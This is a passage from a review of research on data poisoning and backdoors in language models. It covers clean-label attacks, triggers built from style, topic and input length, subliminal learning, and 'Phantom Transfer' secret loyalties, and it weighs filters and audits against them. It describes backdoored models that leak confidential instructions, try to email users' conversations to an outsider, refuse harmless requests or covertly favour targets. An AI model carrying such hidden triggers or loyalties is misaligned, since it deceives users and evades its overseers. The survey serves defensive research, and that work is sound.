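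Researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small language model often used for classification, on 67,439 sentences and phrases from film reviews. Fifty poisoned examples, or 0.07% of the data, made it misclassify 49% of negative test sentences that mentioned a particular film, even though none of the examples contained the film's title. When the examples did contain the title, the model misclassified all of these sentences. Accuracy on other sentences fell by no more than 0.1 percentage points.

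The attack also worked on models that write text, though less well. The team fine-tuned one model on about 50,000 Reddit comments. With 150 poisoned examples (0.3%), nearly 20% of what it wrote about a certain phone was negative. In a German–English translation model trained on 160,239 sentence pairs, 150 poisoned examples (0.09%) produced the mistranslation the researchers wanted in over 40% of tests. For the translation attack, however, they let the poisoned examples share one word with the trigger phrase.

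The poisoned examples hid the trigger, but many were not fluent English and some labels look wrong. One text marked positive ends "a big fat waste of time", and someone checking labels would probably have noticed that label. A reader who checked sentences in order of perplexity, highest first, would have found only 18 of the 50 poisoned ones after reading 622, about 9% of the full sentences in the dataset. Ranking examples by their similarity to the misclassified test sentences worked better, but a defender would still have had to inspect 1,555 examples to find 42 of the 50, and would have needed to know the trigger already.

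Gan and colleagues kept the labels correct but gave up a reusable trigger. Each of their attacks aimed to get one chosen sentence misclassified. They replaced words in correctly labelled training sentences with synonyms until the model represented those sentences much as it represented the chosen one. After training, the model tended to give the chosen sentence the same label as the reworded ones. They attacked classifiers built on BERT, the model RoBERTa is based on.

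| Task | Share of data poisoned | Attempts that succeeded | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | About 0.7% | 98.0% | 2.6 points |
| Offensive posts | About 0.4% | 99.0% | 1.0 point |
| News topics | About 0.3% | 92.8% | 1.1 points |

Three annotators found very little wrong with the poisoned examples. They judged 99% to 100% of the labels correct, compared with 71% to 80% for an attack that inserted rare words and changed labels. They also tried to pick out 40 poisoned sentences mixed with 160 ordinary ones, and scored between 51 and 68 on a scale where 100 is perfect and guessing gives roughly 45 to 50. On two of the three tasks, the poisoned text even had a lower average perplexity than the genuine text.

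ONION, the filter that deletes out-of-place words, left the attack's success rate at 98%. Translating the inputs into German and back reduced it to 88%, and rewriting them with a fixed sentence structure reduced it to 76%.

These success rates are probably somewhat inflated. Gan's team tuned the victim's learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters, to get a high success rate on each dataset. An attacker who only supplies data could not do that. Some of the sentences were also odd in meaning, though fluent and correctly labeled. In one, a synonym swap turned the film *Sleepless in Seattle* into "sleepless in vancouver". Someone who knew the film would have noticed the error, but annotators checking the sentiment had no reason to object to it.

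*KALLIMA* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2022) returned to reusable triggers. It rewords correctly labelled poison so that the text gives the model weaker evidence for its label, which makes the poison more effective. A human reader should still agree with the label.

They tested it on BERT classifiers for the same three tasks, with roughly 2.5% to 5% of the training data poisoned. When the trigger on film reviews was a rare word, mislabelled poison succeeded 100% of the time, simple clean-label poison 56% and reworded clean-label poison 99%. When the trigger was an inserted sentence, simple clean-label poison already succeeded 95% of the time, which left little room for rewording to improve it. How much correct labels weaken the attack evidently depends a good deal on the trigger.

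Five annotators labelled small samples of the film reviews. Their labels matched the labels on the reworded poison about as often as those on the simple clean-label poison, and far more often than those on the mislabelled poison. The rewording raised average perplexity by about 13. The researchers tested no defences. Some of their examples would make a careful reader hesitate. In one news item, "cot death" had become "sleep death", which an LLM judge asked to look for strange wording might well flag, although the topic label is correct.

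### The price of a correct label

Gupta and Krishna measured how many more poisoned examples an attack needs when the labels are correct. They used about 60,600 film-review sentences, a BERT classifier and a single rare word as the trigger. Fewer than 300 mislabelled examples were enough for a 100% success rate. A simple clean-label attack needed close to 3,000, or about 5% of the training data.

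The number of poisoned examples needed varied with the task. For judging whether one sentence follows from another, 1,500 correctly labelled examples out of nearly 393,000 were enough. For spam detection, the simple attack needed more than 10,000, and by then the extra "not spam" examples had unbalanced the dataset so badly that accuracy fell from 99.4% to 52.5%, which any developer would have noticed.

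A tenfold increase in poisoned sentences also makes an auditor more likely to see one. In a random sample of 100 training sentences, the chance of including at least one poisoned sentence is about 39% if there are 300 of them and over 99% if there are 3,000. But the auditor may not recognise it. A mislabelled example is visibly wrong, whereas a correctly labelled one looks suspicious only if the auditor notices the strange word or how often it appears. If the trigger is an ordinary film title, the auditor could read dozens of poisoned reviews and assume that the film was popular.

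Gupta and Krishna then altered the wording of the poisoned sentences, which cut the number needed to as little as 20% of what the simple attack required. Making the trigger look more natural raised the number back to around 1,000, almost three times as many as with the rare word. In these experiments, correct labels and a less conspicuous trigger each increased the number of poisoned sentences the attacker needed.

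Kirci and Gursoy (2025), in *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*, made backdoor attacks more successful by choosing more carefully which correctly labelled examples to poison. Across 48 combinations of classifier, dataset and trigger, with the poisoned share kept at 2%, the average success rate rose from 42% with random choice to 68%, usually with little effect on accuracy.

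Results varied widely around the average. On one hate-speech classifier, an inserted sentence went from never working to always working, while a trigger based on writing style reached a success rate of only 21%. The baseline, random choice, also looks unreliable in places. In six of the 48 combinations, it had a success rate of zero and the classifier's accuracy was exactly 86.0% or 49.9%, which suggests that the classifier was giving every text the same label. Those six account for about a third of the average improvement, so the method probably helps, but by less than the average suggests. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) still describes clean-label attacks as challenging, mainly because triggers are hard to fit into a text without distorting its meaning.

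The gap also appears in larger models that learn many tasks from written instructions. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned such models, with 770 million to 11 billion parameters, on about 5,000 examples from ten datasets. They then measured how often the models labeled negative texts as positive when those texts mentioned a chosen name, using only tasks the models had not trained on.

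| Poisoned examples | Labels | Negative texts called positive |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Wrong | 92.8% |
| 100 | Correct | 55.6% |
| 200 | Correct | 71.6% |
| 400 | Correct | 77.6% |

Using four times as many poisoned examples did not make up for the restriction to correct labels. The smallest model was much harder to poison this way, with a rate of only 24.8%. Wan's team had to remove by hand many candidates whose labels turned out to be wrong, and the ones they kept were often only marginally positive, so an auditor might have disagreed with a few of the labels.

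### What the defences cost

Gupta and Krishna compared defences against their improved clean-label attack. The previous section covered two of them, ONION and voting among classifiers trained on separate parts of the data. They also tried a form of voting that needs less computation, in which a single new model is trained on the votes and is then used alone. Another defence labels each text according to the most similar training examples, and one more paraphrases both the training data and later inputs by translating them into French and back.

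Each cell gives accuracy on clean text, followed by the attack success rate.

| Defence | Film reviews | Sentence pairs | Spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.3% / 100% | 84.3% / 100% | 99.4% / 99.9% |
| Paraphrasing | 89.9% / 35.8% | 83.2% / 11.4% | 96.0% / 24.6% |
| Ten most similar examples | 88.7% / 21.4% | 46.4% / 24.4% | 96.3% / 20.1% |
| One model trained on votes | 88.1% / 13.3% | 79.6% / 10.4% | 96.2% / 11.3% |

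The model trained on votes gave the strongest protection, but it lowered accuracy by 3 to 7 points and required a great deal of computing. Paraphrasing offered a surprisingly good tradeoff on sentence pairs, where it lowered accuracy by only about one point. But the trigger was a meaningless rare word, which a translator is likely to drop, while a faithful translator would have to keep a film title. Gan's result is consistent with this, since translation reduced the success rate only from 98% to 88%.

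Wan's team tested two simpler measures, both on mislabelled poison. One removes the examples on which a partly trained model makes the largest errors. Discarding 6.3% of the training data this way removed half the poison, and after retraining, the attack worked 35.2% of the time. The other stops training after two passes through the data instead of ten, which reduced the attack's success rate from 92.8% to 21.4%. The first measure lowered accuracy by 3.0 points and the second by 4.5.

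The error filter should do worse against plain, correctly labelled poison, because a warm review marked positive produces hardly any error. It may do better against the more efficient clean-label attacks, which are stronger because their texts fit their labels less obviously. An attacker can't easily make poison both efficient and hard for the filter to catch, though none of these studies tested that directly.

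### When the label is a whole answer

People usually agree on whether a film review is positive, but a request to a chatbot can have many acceptable responses. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) therefore adapts the term "clean-label" to mean that a response is grammatical, makes sense and still responds to the request.

The researchers poisoned between 1% and 10% of 52,000 examples. In one experiment the poisoned responses mentioned a brand, and in another they declined harmless requests and gave plausible excuses. The average perplexity was 3.9 for the original responses, 4.9 for those with the brand and 3.7 for the refusals. It would have been hard to catch the brand responses with a perplexity filter, which would have tended to keep the refusals over the original responses. The fine-tuned models mentioned the brand more often as the poisoned share grew.

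This is a much weaker standard than a correct label on a film review. A response can mention a restaurant chain and still be accurate and helpful. But a refusal to answer a reasonable question is a bad answer, even if it's polite, and a reviewer who checked whether each response helped the user would reject it. So the success of this kind of "clean" poison doesn't show that an attack would survive a check of answer quality.

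Even that check is of little use on matters of opinion. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 1,000 evaluations of backdoors that make a model favour or disparage a topic. Negative bias was easier to plant than positive bias. The two defences tested could remove the bias, but one substantially reduced the model's general ability and the other needed a lot of computing. However, the attacker is the model's own developer, who can poison as much of the fine-tuning data as they like, so we can learn little from the study about what a supplier could do with a handful of slanted but defensible answers.

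A response can also be harmless without being a proper answer. In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) found that about 50 examples with harmless responses could weaken some models' refusals of dangerous requests, though a more strongly safety-trained model was largely unaffected. Souly and colleagues similarly found that 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough to backdoor a fine-tuned chatbot, even when the amount of clean data varied a hundredfold.

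*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes the hardest case for an auditor. In one experiment, users ask for the name of a bird. The poisoned answers are real names from an 1838 book that are no longer in use, and every poisoned request contains the same user name. The researchers fine-tuned two small chatbots on 600 such examples, then asked them general questions unrelated to birds. When the questions contained that user name, at most 10% of the answers sounded like they came from the 19th century. When the researchers added 20,000 clean examples, with other user names and current bird names, the share rose to 72% for one model and 77% for the other. It stayed low for questions with other user names.

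Diluting the poison had made it stronger. Clarke's team explain this with a regression model. Let *a* be how far the model attributes the old-fashioned style to the bird task, and *b* how far it attributes it to the user name. In the poisoned examples the two always occur together, so the data determine only their sum:

$$a + b = 1$$

Training tends to link the style mostly to the task, which keeps *b*, the weight on the name, small. A general question that contains only the name therefore gets little of the style. Clean examples that contain the task without the name or the style push *a*, the weight on the task, towards 0, so *b* has to rise towards 1. The effect was strongest when the clean data closely resembled the poison, and unrelated instruction data did not produce it.

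A developer who vets a supplier's dataset by fine-tuning a test model on it alone could therefore see almost nothing wrong, and then create the backdoor by mixing that dataset with unpoisoned data of the same kind. The test would need to use the mixture the developer plans to train on.

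## Fluent text and triggers made of style or topic

In most of the attacks so far, the trigger is a specific piece of text, such as a rare word, an inserted sentence, a film title or a user name. An attacker can also use a property of the whole text as the trigger, such as its sentence structure, style or subject. Every word in such a text can fit its context, so a word-level filter has nothing to remove.

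ONION, for example, scores a word by how much the sentence's perplexity falls when the word is deleted. Suppose the trigger is a sentence that opens with a subordinate clause, and a reviewer of *The Glass Orchard* writes, "When the lights came up, I was crying." A language model might give this a perplexity of 15. Deleting "lights" leaves "When the came up, I was crying", which might have a perplexity of 60, so the word would score 15 − 60 = −45. The stray word "gasket" scored about 68 in the earlier example, so ONION would delete "gasket" but leave this sentence unchanged. With a much lower threshold, ONION might delete a word or two, but the sentence would probably still open with a subordinate clause.

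### Sentence structure

Qi, Li and colleagues (2021), several of whom had also developed ONION, tested a trigger of this kind in *Hidden Killer*. They used a paraphrasing program to rewrite training sentences into a structure rare in the dataset, then gave every rewritten sentence the label they wanted. The table shows attack success rates on BERT classifiers before and after ONION cleaned the test inputs.

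| Trigger | Film reviews | Offensive posts | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 100% / 40.3% | 100% / 52.7% | 100% / 52.3% |
| Inserted sentence | 100% / 81.3% | 100% / 58.7% | 100% / 36.6% |
| Sentence structure | 98.2% / 98.0% | 99.2% / 98.9% | 99.9% / 97.7% |

People did no better than ONION. Three annotators read 40 rewritten film-review sentences mixed with 160 ordinary ones and voted on which ones a machine had altered. Their F1 score for the poison was 9.9 out of 100, compared with 72.5 when the trigger was a rare word and 86.8 when it was an inserted sentence. Picking 40 sentences at random would score about 20. The poison's average perplexity was 187, compared with 224 for the ordinary sentences, so a filter that removes high-perplexity text would tend to keep it.

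But the attack poisoned at least 20% of the training data, and many of the labels were wrong. Relabelling even 50 sentences would probably have turned up several errors. *Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* (You, Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023) tested sentence structure as a trigger with correct labels and only 1% of the data poisoned, and the attack succeeded on 27% of film reviews. The classifier was also different, RoBERTa, but that probably doesn't explain such a large drop. The rewriting also made longer texts clumsy. On news items, it raised average perplexity by 149 and added about six grammatical errors per item. The human test in *Hidden Killer* covered only short film-review sentences.

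Researchers still use the easier form of the attack. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) describes testing a new defence against this form, with changed labels and a tenth of the eligible examples poisoned.

Defences aimed at whole sentences did better than ONION. Qi and colleagues translated film reviews into Chinese and back, which lowered the attack's success rate only from 98% to 92%. Rewriting every input into a very common sentence structure lowered it to 62%, but accuracy on clean reviews fell by almost 12 points. *Defense Against Syntactic Textual Backdoor Attacks with Token Substitution* (2024) reports F1 scores mostly above 90 for detecting several variants of the attack, usually far higher than those of rival methods. The approach is plausible because replacing a sentence's words can destroy its meaning but leave its structure intact, so a backdoor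 triggered by the structure should still fire. However, the defender has to suspect that sentence structure is the trigger before using this method.

A defender who already has examples of the poison can detect it much more easily. Qi and colleagues trained a small classifier on BERT's representations to distinguish rewritten sentences from originals, and it was about 97% accurate, even though human annotators couldn't find the poison. This fits Kaneko's argument that a defender with enough labelled examples can learn the same rule as the victim model.

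### Style

Wencong You and colleagues had a language model rewrite texts in a chosen style, such as that of the Bible, a sports commentator or young people's slang. A positive review stayed positive, so the labels were correct. With 1% of the film-review data poisoned, or about 69 sentences, the attack succeeded 92% of the time with the Biblical style and 26% with the style of a tweet.

Five students who labelled the rewritten reviews agreed with the intended label for 98 of 100 Biblical reviews and all 100 tweets, compared with 97 of 100 original reviews. The researchers did not ask them to pick out the poisoned reviews, so they did not measure how often people would detect them. Someone reading film reviews would surely notice one written in the language of scripture, and the researchers acknowledge that more distinctive styles may be more effective but also easier to spot.

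The researchers then tested defences against a stronger version of the attack. CUBE groups training examples by their representations and removes the outliers. REACT, the researchers' own defence, is used after a developer has discovered an attack and collected examples of it. The developer adds new texts in the attacker's style but with other labels, then retrains the model. Once the training data includes negative reviews in a Biblical style, the style no longer predicts praise. The table gives success rates for the Biblical style.

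| Defence | Film reviews | Abusive posts | Implicit hate speech | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7% | 99.9% | 99.0% | 99.9% |
| ONION | 97.6% | 100% | 99.0% | 99.9% |
| CUBE | 55.5% | 99.9% | 99.0% | 17.6% |
| REACT | 50.7% | 4.8% | 25.8% | 37.7% |

With four new examples for every five poisoned ones, REACT caused no noticeable loss of accuracy. It was the most consistent of the defences, although CUBE beat it on news for two of the four styles tested. But REACT repairs a model after someone has identified the style, so it doesn't help an auditor find the poisoned examples.

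Emotional tone can also be a trigger. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) describes experiments on larger language models with 1% of a news dataset poisoned. ONION reduced the success rate of an attack with inserted words to 26% on one model, but the emotional trigger still succeeded at least 98% of the time on all four models tested. CUBE also failed, because the emotional texts' representations overlapped with those of clean texts. The paper concludes that defences aimed at words or local features are inherently ineffective against style. This is too strong for clustering, since CUBE reduced the Biblical attack's success rate from nearly 100% to 18% on the same news dataset. How well clustering works probably depends on how unusual the style is.

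### Topics

*Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) notes that filtering out words closely linked to one label works only for classification, because other data, such as a chatbot's fine-tuning data, have no labels. If the trigger is a topic, the words associated with it also appear in harmless text about that topic.

Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, planted biases on three topics. They wanted the model to answer questions on these topics as though someone had added a hidden instruction, such as to be subtly negative. The poisoned examples paired ordinary questions with slanted answers and never contained the instruction. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 52,002 examples, 520 of them poisoned.

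As few as 52 poisoned examples raised the share of negative answers about Joe Biden from 0% to 40%. The researchers read the model's answers and found the bias hard to identify without consulting other sources. They then tried using an LLM judge to score every training example for accuracy and discarded those below a threshold. The last column of the table is calculated from the size and poisoned share of the filtered datasets.

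| Planted bias | Answers with that bias, clean model | Answers with that bias, poisoned model | Poison the judge removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden, negative | 0% | 44.5% | 97% |
| OpenAI, negative | 6% | 72% | Over 99% |
| Abortion, negative | 10% | 32% | 88% |
| Joe Biden, positive | 82.5% | 93% | 80% |
| OpenAI, positive | 82% | 97% | 98% |
| Abortion, positive | 35.5% | 73% | 84% |

These true positive rates came with a high false positive rate. The judge also discarded about 82% of the clean examples, leaving roughly 9,200 of the 52,002. For the positive bias towards Biden, it did no better than discarding examples at random, and the poisoned share rose from 1% to 1.14%. It did much better with negative answers about Biden and OpenAI, probably because unprompted criticism makes an answer to a neutral question worse. Praise is harder to fault when most ordinary answers are already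 favourable.

Yan and colleagues report that filtering reduced the bias to about the clean model's level for both OpenAI attacks and for negative answers about Biden. It weakened the other three biases but did not eliminate them. A modern judge might achieve the same reduction with fewer false alarms, but a 2023 result can't establish that. Telling the finished model to avoid bias had almost no effect on the planted opinions.

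Later work confirms that opinions about a topic are easy to plant, at least when there is little clean data. In *Propaganda AI*, Min, Pham and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four models on 100 negative answers about a public figure and 100 balanced answers on other subjects. Afterward, 73% to 88% of the models' answers about that person were negative. However, half of the fine-tuning data was poisoned, and no outside supplier could be sure of providing such a large share. Das and colleagues found that topics were generally more effective than fixed words as triggers for negative bias.

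*SteganoBackdoor* (Xue, Zhang and Xie, 2025) attacked classifiers using the names of people and things as triggers, with less than 1% of the data poisoned. The researchers ran several curation filters together, under conditions that favoured the defender. In sixteen of the settings, the filters cut the attack's success rate from over 90% to between 0% and 48% when the poisoned sentences contained the name. When the poisoned sentences were fluent and never mentioned the name, the success rate after filtering was between 57% and more than 99%. Filters can therefore remove much of the poison that contains the trigger name, but searching the data for a name gives little assurance that it isn't a trigger. The attack starts from sentences that plainly contradict their labels, so a person relabelling the data might still catch some of the concealed poison.

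### A trigger outside the wording

Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026), in *MetaBackdoor*, used the length of the input as a trigger, regardless of the text's content or style. Language models process tokens in parallel, so they need separate information about each token's position to recover the word order. A model can also infer the input's length from this information. In one experiment, the researchers kept the words of short inputs unchanged but spread out the position numbers. The share of inputs that received the attacker's label rose from 24%, the normal rate for that label, to 100%.

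The backdoor succeeded at least 96% of the time on four models with roughly 4 to 7 billion parameters, and 90 poisoned examples were enough for an average success rate of 91%. In the classification tests, the researchers had replaced the correct labels, so ordinary relabelling could still expose this poison. ONION failed to expose it even at its strictest setting, which lowered the success rate from 100% to 90.5% only because deleting words made some inputs too short to set off the backdoor. Another defence, STRIP, mixes extra text into an input and checks whether the model's answer stays suspiciously constant. It detected the backdoor only when the extra text made the input long enough.

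Wen and colleagues think a tester could detect the backdoor by comparing inputs with similar meanings but different lengths and looking for a sudden change in behaviour. Existing defences missed it because nobody had designed them to vary input length.

### What broad triggers cost the attacker

A common trigger also occurs in clean data, where correct examples contradict the poison. Qi and colleagues compared a sentence structure found in 32% of the film reviews with one found in 0.01%. Suppose that 20% of the 6,920 training sentences are poisoned, or 1,384, and that half of the clean sentences are positive. With the common structure, about 1,780 clean sentences share the trigger, so the proportion of sentences with that structure labelled positive is

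$$\frac{1384 + 890}{1384 + 1780} \approx 72\%$$

In one experiment, a rare sentence structure worked as a trigger 97% of the time, compared with 89% for a common one. The common structure also did more damage to the model's ordinary performance, with accuracy of 86.6% compared with 90.4% for the rare structure.

Topics have the same weakness. In a separate test with half as much poison as in the table, Yan and colleagues added unbiased answers about Biden to the training data. Once these outnumbered the poisoned answers two to one, the share of negative answers fell from 44.5% to 13%. The unbiased answers contained the trigger, so they taught the model that a question about Biden did not call for criticism. Clean data had the opposite effect in the experiment by Clarke's team because it lacked the trigger. A developer can defend subjects it considers likely targets this way, but it can't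 cover every controversial subject in advance.

Users can also set off a broad trigger by accident. If a developer tests the poisoned Biden model on 10,000 ordinary questions and 20 mention him, about nine will get negative answers, compared with none from a clean model. A meaningless string used as a trigger would probably never come up. The developer could easily overlook nine answers among 10,000, but not after sorting the results by topic. Another model also rated the poisoned model's answers about Biden at 5.3 out of 10, down from 7.3, while its answers to general questions barely changed. The bias against OpenAI spread slightly to a rival, DeepMind, where negative answers rose from 6.2% to 11.5%.

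The length trigger was imprecise too. Wen and colleagues trained a model to reveal its confidential instructions when the input exceeded a certain length, but it also did so in 15% of tests where the input was four tokens too short. In another test, the model was supposed to try to email the user's conversation to an outsider once the chat grew long enough. It tried to in 1% of the shortest conversations and 78% of the longest. Any tester who held long conversations with the model would probably see these attempts.

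Biased answers are harder to interpret, because untampered models have slants of their own. Min and colleagues built an audit that asks a model each question six times, groups the answers by meaning and computes their semantic entropy:

$$\mathrm{SE} = -\sum_i P(C_i)\log P(C_i)$$

Here *P*(*C*ᵢ) is the share of answers in group *i*. Six answers with the same meaning give 0, and an even split between two meanings gives 0.69. The audit flags a model when its answers are unusually uniform and differ from those of most other models. In a test on five widely used models, it flagged at least one model on nine of twelve sensitive topics. Min and colleagues do not claim that anyone tampered with these models, and say that distinguishing manipulation from ordinary bias would take other evidence, such as records of the training data.

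Machine-written poison may have regularities that the attacker didn't intend. You et al. included a version in which the language model reworded each text without being asked for a particular style. The rewording alone worked as a trigger, with success rates of 40% on film reviews, 50% on implicit hate speech, 85% on abusive posts and 96% on news. The victim model had evidently learned to detect something in the other model's writing. The researchers suggest that perfectly formed sentences without grammatical errors may stand out in some kinds of data. On film reviews, the rewording lowered average perplexity by 363, so a filter that also flagged text that was too predictable might have found it.

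That clue is useful only if people wrote the clean data. In a fine-tuning set like Olmo 3's, where other models wrote the responses, fluent machine prose is normal, and filtering it out would remove most of the clean examples along with the poison.

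## Hidden traits carried by harmless-looking data

In most of the attacks so far, a well-informed reader could find clues in the training data, such as slanted answers about Joe Biden or obsolete bird names. But a model can also acquire a trait from data in which no single example shows either the trait or a trigger. Researchers first noticed this in distillation, the common practice of training one model, the student, on text written by another, the teacher.

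### Subliminal learning

In July 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student model can pick up its teacher's preferences from text unrelated to those preferences, which they called subliminal learning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment. Researchers instruct a teacher to love owls and ask it to continue short lists of numbers. They discard every reply that contains anything except numbers in the requested format, and fine-tune a student on the rest. The student starts as a copy of the same base model but never receives the instruction about owls. Afterwards it often names the owl as its favourite animal, and it brings up owls in answers to everyday questions.

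The format check rules out the simplest explanation, that the teacher mentioned owls. To rule out a side effect of training on numbers, researchers also fine-tune a control student on numbers from a teacher with a neutral instruction. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) compared the change that fine-tuning made inside each student with the change that the trait instruction made inside the teacher. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation, the control students stayed at about 0.1, while the score of students trained on the biased teacher's numbers rose steadily during training.

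The strength of the effect depends heavily on the training method. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned students on 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher. A student named the cat 3% of the time when training could adjust all of its parameters, and 87% of the time when they froze the model and trained only the smallest version of an add-on, using a popular money-saving method called low-rank adaptation. Using more distinct sequences also strengthened the effect. So did penalties that kept the student close to its original parameters, even though developers often use such restraints to limit the side effects of fine-tuning.

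Researchers still disagree about whether students acquire the trait when training can adjust every parameter. Blank and colleagues saw no effect in three models trained this way, while Feng and colleagues found that such students can acquire the trait but need far more data. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) notes that demonstrations usually rely on tens of thousands of examples. The trait can also be hard to measure. Many of the Feng team's students answered "Qwen", the model's own name, when asked for a favourite animal in one word, yet mentioned their teacher's animal in everyday answers. An auditor who asked only the direct question would have missed the trait.

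Subliminal learning through numbers mostly fails when the student and teacher come from unrelated models. In the original work, Qwen barely changed after training on numbers from GPT-4o. Feng's team found only weak transfer between different base models. An attacker using this effect would therefore need a teacher closely related to the victim's model, which is much harder to get if the victim's base model is private than if the victim fine-tunes a public one.

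### Backdoors that a model infers

The preference in these experiments shows up all the time, whereas a backdoor changes a model's behaviour only when a trigger is present. Jan Betley and colleagues, also in 2025, introduced inductive backdoors, in which a model learns both the trigger and the matching behaviour by generalising from its training data. Suppose a chatbot is fine-tuned on questions dated between 1920 and 1980, each answered in the style of its decade. A model that has learned the pattern may answer a question dated 2010 in the style of 2010. No training example contains that date or that style, so a search for either finds nothing.

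The available tests suggest that the data behind such effects can be easier to spot than this implies. Draganov and colleagues ran filters on two datasets from Betley's team. One consists of facts about Hitler, and models trained on it adopted his persona. A word-frequency filter tuned to the attack and an LLM judge given a full description of it both caught every poisoned example, and the judge wrongly flagged only 0.07% of the clean ones. Only the judge could catch the other dataset, the one about Israeli dishes. A single fact about Hitler can be true and harmless, but many of them together are conspicuous to someone who has been told what to look for. Detection would be harder for a judge without the description, but these tests don't measure how much harder.

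### Phantom Transfer

Draganov's team then built a dataset meant to be harder to filter than any of these. They were concerned about secret loyalties, which are planted dispositions to covertly advance a particular person's or group's interests. They wanted to know whether data filters could stop poisoned data that hides its trait, as the data in subliminal learning does, but consists of ordinary text and works on unrelated models.

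Researchers instructed a teacher model to favour one of four arbitrary targets (Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom) and to answer everyday requests briefly. They then removed every answer that a list of search patterns or an LLM judge flagged for referring to the target or hinting at affection for it. The remaining answers look like training data for a terse assistant. For example, one explains an API, a means for programs to communicate, as "A software intermediary."

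They fine-tuned four students on the results: GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 Mini from OpenAI, Gemma 3 from Google, and OLMo 2. To measure the attack success rate, they asked each student 50 versions of a question about its favourite religion, leader or country and counted how often it named the target. Students trained on clean short answers almost never named it, while those trained on the poisoned answers did so far more often in nearly all combinations, even when the teacher came from a different company.

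The strength of the effect was hard to predict. On three further students, the success rate was 6%, 74% and 96% for Reagan, and 38%, 40% and 12% for Catholicism. GPT-4.1 failed as a teacher when the trait was affection for Stalin, perhaps because its safety training kept it from adopting that persona.

### Why equal rates mean no information

Some kinds of filter had caught every example with a fixed, unusual string, but the same kinds flagged very little of the Phantom Transfer data from the Gemma teacher.

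| Filter | Share of poisoned examples flagged, across the four targets |
|---|---|
| Word frequency, basic | 4.1% to 5.1% |
| Word frequency, tuned to the attack | 4.3% to 5.4% |
| LLM judge, basic | 0.1% to 1.2% |
| LLM judge with a full description of the attack | 1.4% to 5.8% |

A true positive rate of 5% would be useful if the filter never flagged clean data. But the basic word-frequency filter also flagged 3.6% of the clean short answers, and the basic judge flagged 7.8% of them. What a flag tells the developer depends on the ratio of the two rates:

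$$\text{odds of poison after a flag} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{\text{true positive rate}}{\text{false positive rate}}$$

If a filter flags poisoned and clean answers at the same rate, the ratio of the two rates is 1, and a flag doesn't change the odds that an answer is poisoned. Take 10,000 answers, 1,000 of them poisoned, and a filter that flags 5% of each kind. It flags 50 poisoned answers and 450 clean ones, so one in ten flagged answers is poisoned, the same as in the whole dataset. Deleting them leaves 950 poisoned answers among 9,500, which is still one in ten and the same result, on average, as deleting 500 answers at random.

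The basic judge did worse. It flagged clean answers at least six times as often as poisoned ones, so in a mixed dataset, deleting what it flagged would slightly raise the poisoned share.

The informed judge is harder to assess because the main results don't include its false positive rate on clean short answers. Some of what it flagged was a real trace. In the data favouring the United Kingdom, it removed a list of easily forgotten party supplies that included "bin liners", and a sympathy message that began "Oh, love, how dreadful." Both are British English that an American assistant would be unlikely to write, but most of the poisoned answers contained nothing so obvious.

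### What happened after filtering

The next table gives attack success rates for GPT-4.1 Mini after the researchers applied a defence and trained the model on the remaining data. Random removal is the comparison.

| Defence | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal of 10% | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Judge with a full description | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
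| Paraphrasing every answer | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |
| Classifier trained on real poison | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |

With only 50 questions, a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so differences of about ten points may be chance. Draganov and colleagues describe the reductions from the judge and from paraphrasing as marginal, which is fair for the judge but understates the effect of paraphrasing. Having another model reword every answer did not reliably stop the attack, but it cut the success rate by more than half for three of the four targets, and on the full GPT-4.1 it cut the rate for Stalin from 33% to 8%.

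The researchers trained the classifier in the last row on actual poisoned examples for the same four targets, an advantage no real defender would have, then discarded everything it did not label clean. This eliminated the preference for Stalin but left the other three in place. The classifier sorted answers into five groups (clean or one of the four targets) with only about 30% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing. Samples of the poison help much less when each carries so little of the signal. By comparison, the classifier that Qi's team trained to recognise an unusual sentence structure was about 97% accurate.

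The team also made a conditional version in which mentioning Reagan increased a model's preference for Catholicism. Half of its 50,000 examples were poisoned, and neither subject appeared openly in the data. The backdoor survived paraphrasing and the informed judge, but questions that mentioned the United States also triggered it to some extent. A version with the two subjects swapped worked much worse.

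### Audits of the trained models

If the filters fail, a developer can still examine the finished model. Draganov's team tried three kinds of model audit. The first used Petri, an automated tool that has one language model question the suspect model while another checks the conversation for signs of trouble. Petri's scores barely differed between the poisoned models and a clean one. The second, a pre-fill audit, starts the model's reply with chosen words and checks how the model continues. Its results were mixed.

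Asking the model about its favourite things worked best. A judge concluded that something was off in 100% of the tests of a model with the ordinary pro-Reagan poison, but also in 30% of the tests of a clean model. By the formula above, that verdict multiplies the odds of tampering by a little over three, which is enough to justify a closer look but not to conclude that the model was tampered with. Both direct questions and pre-fill audits did substantially worse on the conditional version, because the model behaves more or less normally when the auditor doesn't mention Reagan.

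### How far the Phantom Transfer results reach

In the main experiments, every training example was poisoned. When the researchers varied the mixture, success depended on the share of poisoned examples, whereas the success of the Souly team's backdoors depended on the absolute number. Poisoning worked about as well with 2,000 poisoned examples and 3,000 clean ones as with 4,000 and 6,000. A contractor who supplies 1% of a fine-tuning set could therefore probably achieve little this way. A developer who has one outside model write all the responses is much closer to the experimental setup.

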